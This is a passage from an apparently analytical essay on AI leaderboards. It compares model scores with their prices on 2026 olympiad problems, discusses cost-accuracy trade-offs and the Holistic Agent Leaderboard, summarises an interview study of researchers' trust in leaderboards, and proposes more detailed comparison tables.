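When several systems have perfect or nearly perfect scores, cost may be the most useful remaining difference between them. In *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020), Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argued that a leaderboard based on accuracy alone can be a poor guide to what its users value. The argument assumes that price, delay and energy use matter to users, and that they matter more to some users than to others. Users can look up a system's price per token, but only a test can measure how many tokens it will use on a task.

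Cline ran eight models on the six problems of 2026 and measured both scores and prices. Two AI models graded the proofs without being told which model had written each one, and a third settled disagreements. The last column below lists any model that scored at least as well for less money.

| Model | Score out of 42 | Price | At least as good for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 | None |
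| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | $0.23 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |

A ranking by score would put Claude Fable 5 second and DeepSeek V4 Flash well below it. Once price is included, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash are sensible choices for this task. The choice between them depends on whether GPT-5.6 Sol's extra 12 points are worth about three dollars.

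DeepSeek V4 Flash is also an open-weight model. Its 284 billion parameters would take up about 142 gigabytes at four bits each, so a university group with two or three large GPUs could run it. It passed the 2026 gold threshold of 29 points. As far as anyone knows, no university could have done that with its own equipment two years earlier.

However, Cline's figures make the models look like better value than they are, because it kept each model's best score on each problem from several attempts but counted the price of only one run. If a model needed three attempts at every problem, its real price would be about three times as high. This would hardly affect the comparison between DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Fable 5, since their prices differ by a factor of about 140. But DeepSeek V4 Flash would have missed gold with two points fewer, so its medal may depend on the extra attempts.

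### When neither system is better

A score can also depend on how much a user is willing to spend on each question. Suppose two systems get these results on the same test:

| Budget per question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 62% |
| $1 | 66% | 70% |
| $10 | 84% | 74% |

An ordinary leaderboard would show only each system's best score, 84% for A and 74% for B, and put A first. A contest with a limit of $1 per question would put B first. Neither system dominates the other, because each scores higher at some budgets.

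Whether A or B is the better choice depends on the job. A charity with $1,000 and 10,000 questions can spend 10 cents on each, so B would give it 6,200 correct answers and A only 4,000. An engineering firm might have 100 questions and gain $200 from each correct answer. If it spent $10 per question on A, it would gain $16,800 and spend $1,000, leaving $15,800. With B, it would do best by spending $1 per question, which would leave $13,900. With these figures, A is the better choice for the firm when a correct answer is worth more than about $64.

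Comparing systems by score and cost can't establish whether A or B is better for everyone, but it can rule out some other systems. If system C scored 60% at $1 per question, nobody concerned only with accuracy and price would need it, because B scores 62% at 10 cents.

Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues apply this approach to AI agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, described in a 2025 paper of the same name. They run agents through common testing software and report cost beside accuracy. For the paper they carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. In most of their comparisons, setting a model to reason more lowered its accuracy, although readers of an ordinary leaderboard might assume that the most expensive setting is the best.

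Running every system in the same way removes many of the differences that Tao worried about, and a funded university project can afford $40,000. However, an agent's performance also depends on the software that lets the model use tools, so a common set-up may suit some models better than others. ARC Prize's results for its video games showed that this effect can be large.

Price is a flawed measure of resources too. A rich company can improve its position on the chart by selling its model at a loss, while a university that runs a model on its own GPUs has no price to plot. Prices also change, so an old chart can mislead. Most importantly, the price of an answer doesn't show what the developer spent on training, staff or failed experiments. A chart of score against price therefore helps people choose a system to use, but it doesn't show which team did the most with limited means.

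### How researchers use leaderboards

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer science researchers how they use leaderboards for language models. Three worked in NLP, two in human–computer interaction, two in systems or privacy, and one in another area. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two were postdocs. None is described as working for a company.

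All eight distrusted leaderboards to some degree but were willing to use them as a rough guide, for example to narrow down a list of models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Seven also knew that companies can tune their models to fixed benchmarks, and one mentioned Meta's experimental version of Llama 4.

All three NLP researchers said reviewers expect them to compare their methods with the top-ranked models. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems or privacy reported no such pressure. One participant called this unfair because academics lack the resources of a researcher at Google. Reviewers in that participant's field sometimes asked why a paper had not used a larger model, even when the university could not have afforded to run one. Respondents to the 2021 survey of NLP researchers reported similar requests.

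A common leaderboard can also affect researchers who never enter a contest, because it makes the best commercial score easy to find and a reviewer can then treat that score as the standard for every paper. ACL Rolling Review's guidance on closed baselines should reduce this pressure, but a reviewer can still ask for a comparison with the largest open-weight model, which may be just as far out of reach.

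Seven of the eight participants wanted leaderboards to show cost, the most requested missing feature. Five wanted separate scores for different tasks, and some asked for margins of error. All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena, to fixed benchmarks.

The interviews give some evidence of how leaderboards can affect academics, but eight people are far too few to show how common these effects or views are. Most participants were recruited through one university or through other participants' contacts, and one researcher conducted and analysed all the interviews. Five participants had known little or nothing about such leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed everyone examples of the different kinds, so some of the preferences may be first impressions.

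### One table with several comparisons

The arguments for a common ranking support testing academic and commercial systems on the same questions and listing them in one table, but critics object to what readers infer from the order. Organisers can address much of this objection by letting readers compare only systems that share a condition, such as a price limit, a model size or open weights. WMT already does something similar, comparing constrained systems with each other as well as with unconstrained ones.

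For each system, the table would need to list the exact version, the test date, the number of attempts, their total cost and who ran the test. A reader could then see that the two gold-medal scores of 2025 came from different procedures, or that Kimi K3's two scores came from different testers. The table could include closed systems without requiring every paper to use them as a baseline.

Sorting entries by employer would be much less useful, because the label "academic" wouldn't show a system's reliance on companies' models or what it cost to run. Scientific American describes IMProofBench, a system by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that did best in a test on difficult mathematics problems, with six or seven out of ten. It was built around a ChatGPT model and could consult a "council" of others, including Claude and Gemini, and the charges sometimes came to almost $1,000.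 Like the University of Amsterdam's entry at WMT, it was an academic system made from commercial models.

Even a complete table could not show why a closed system won. To explain the result, its developer would have to disclose the training data, the compute and the software around the model, and competing companies have little reason to do so. Researchers who want to know which idea is better will still need experiments that give every team the same data, starting model and tuning budget.
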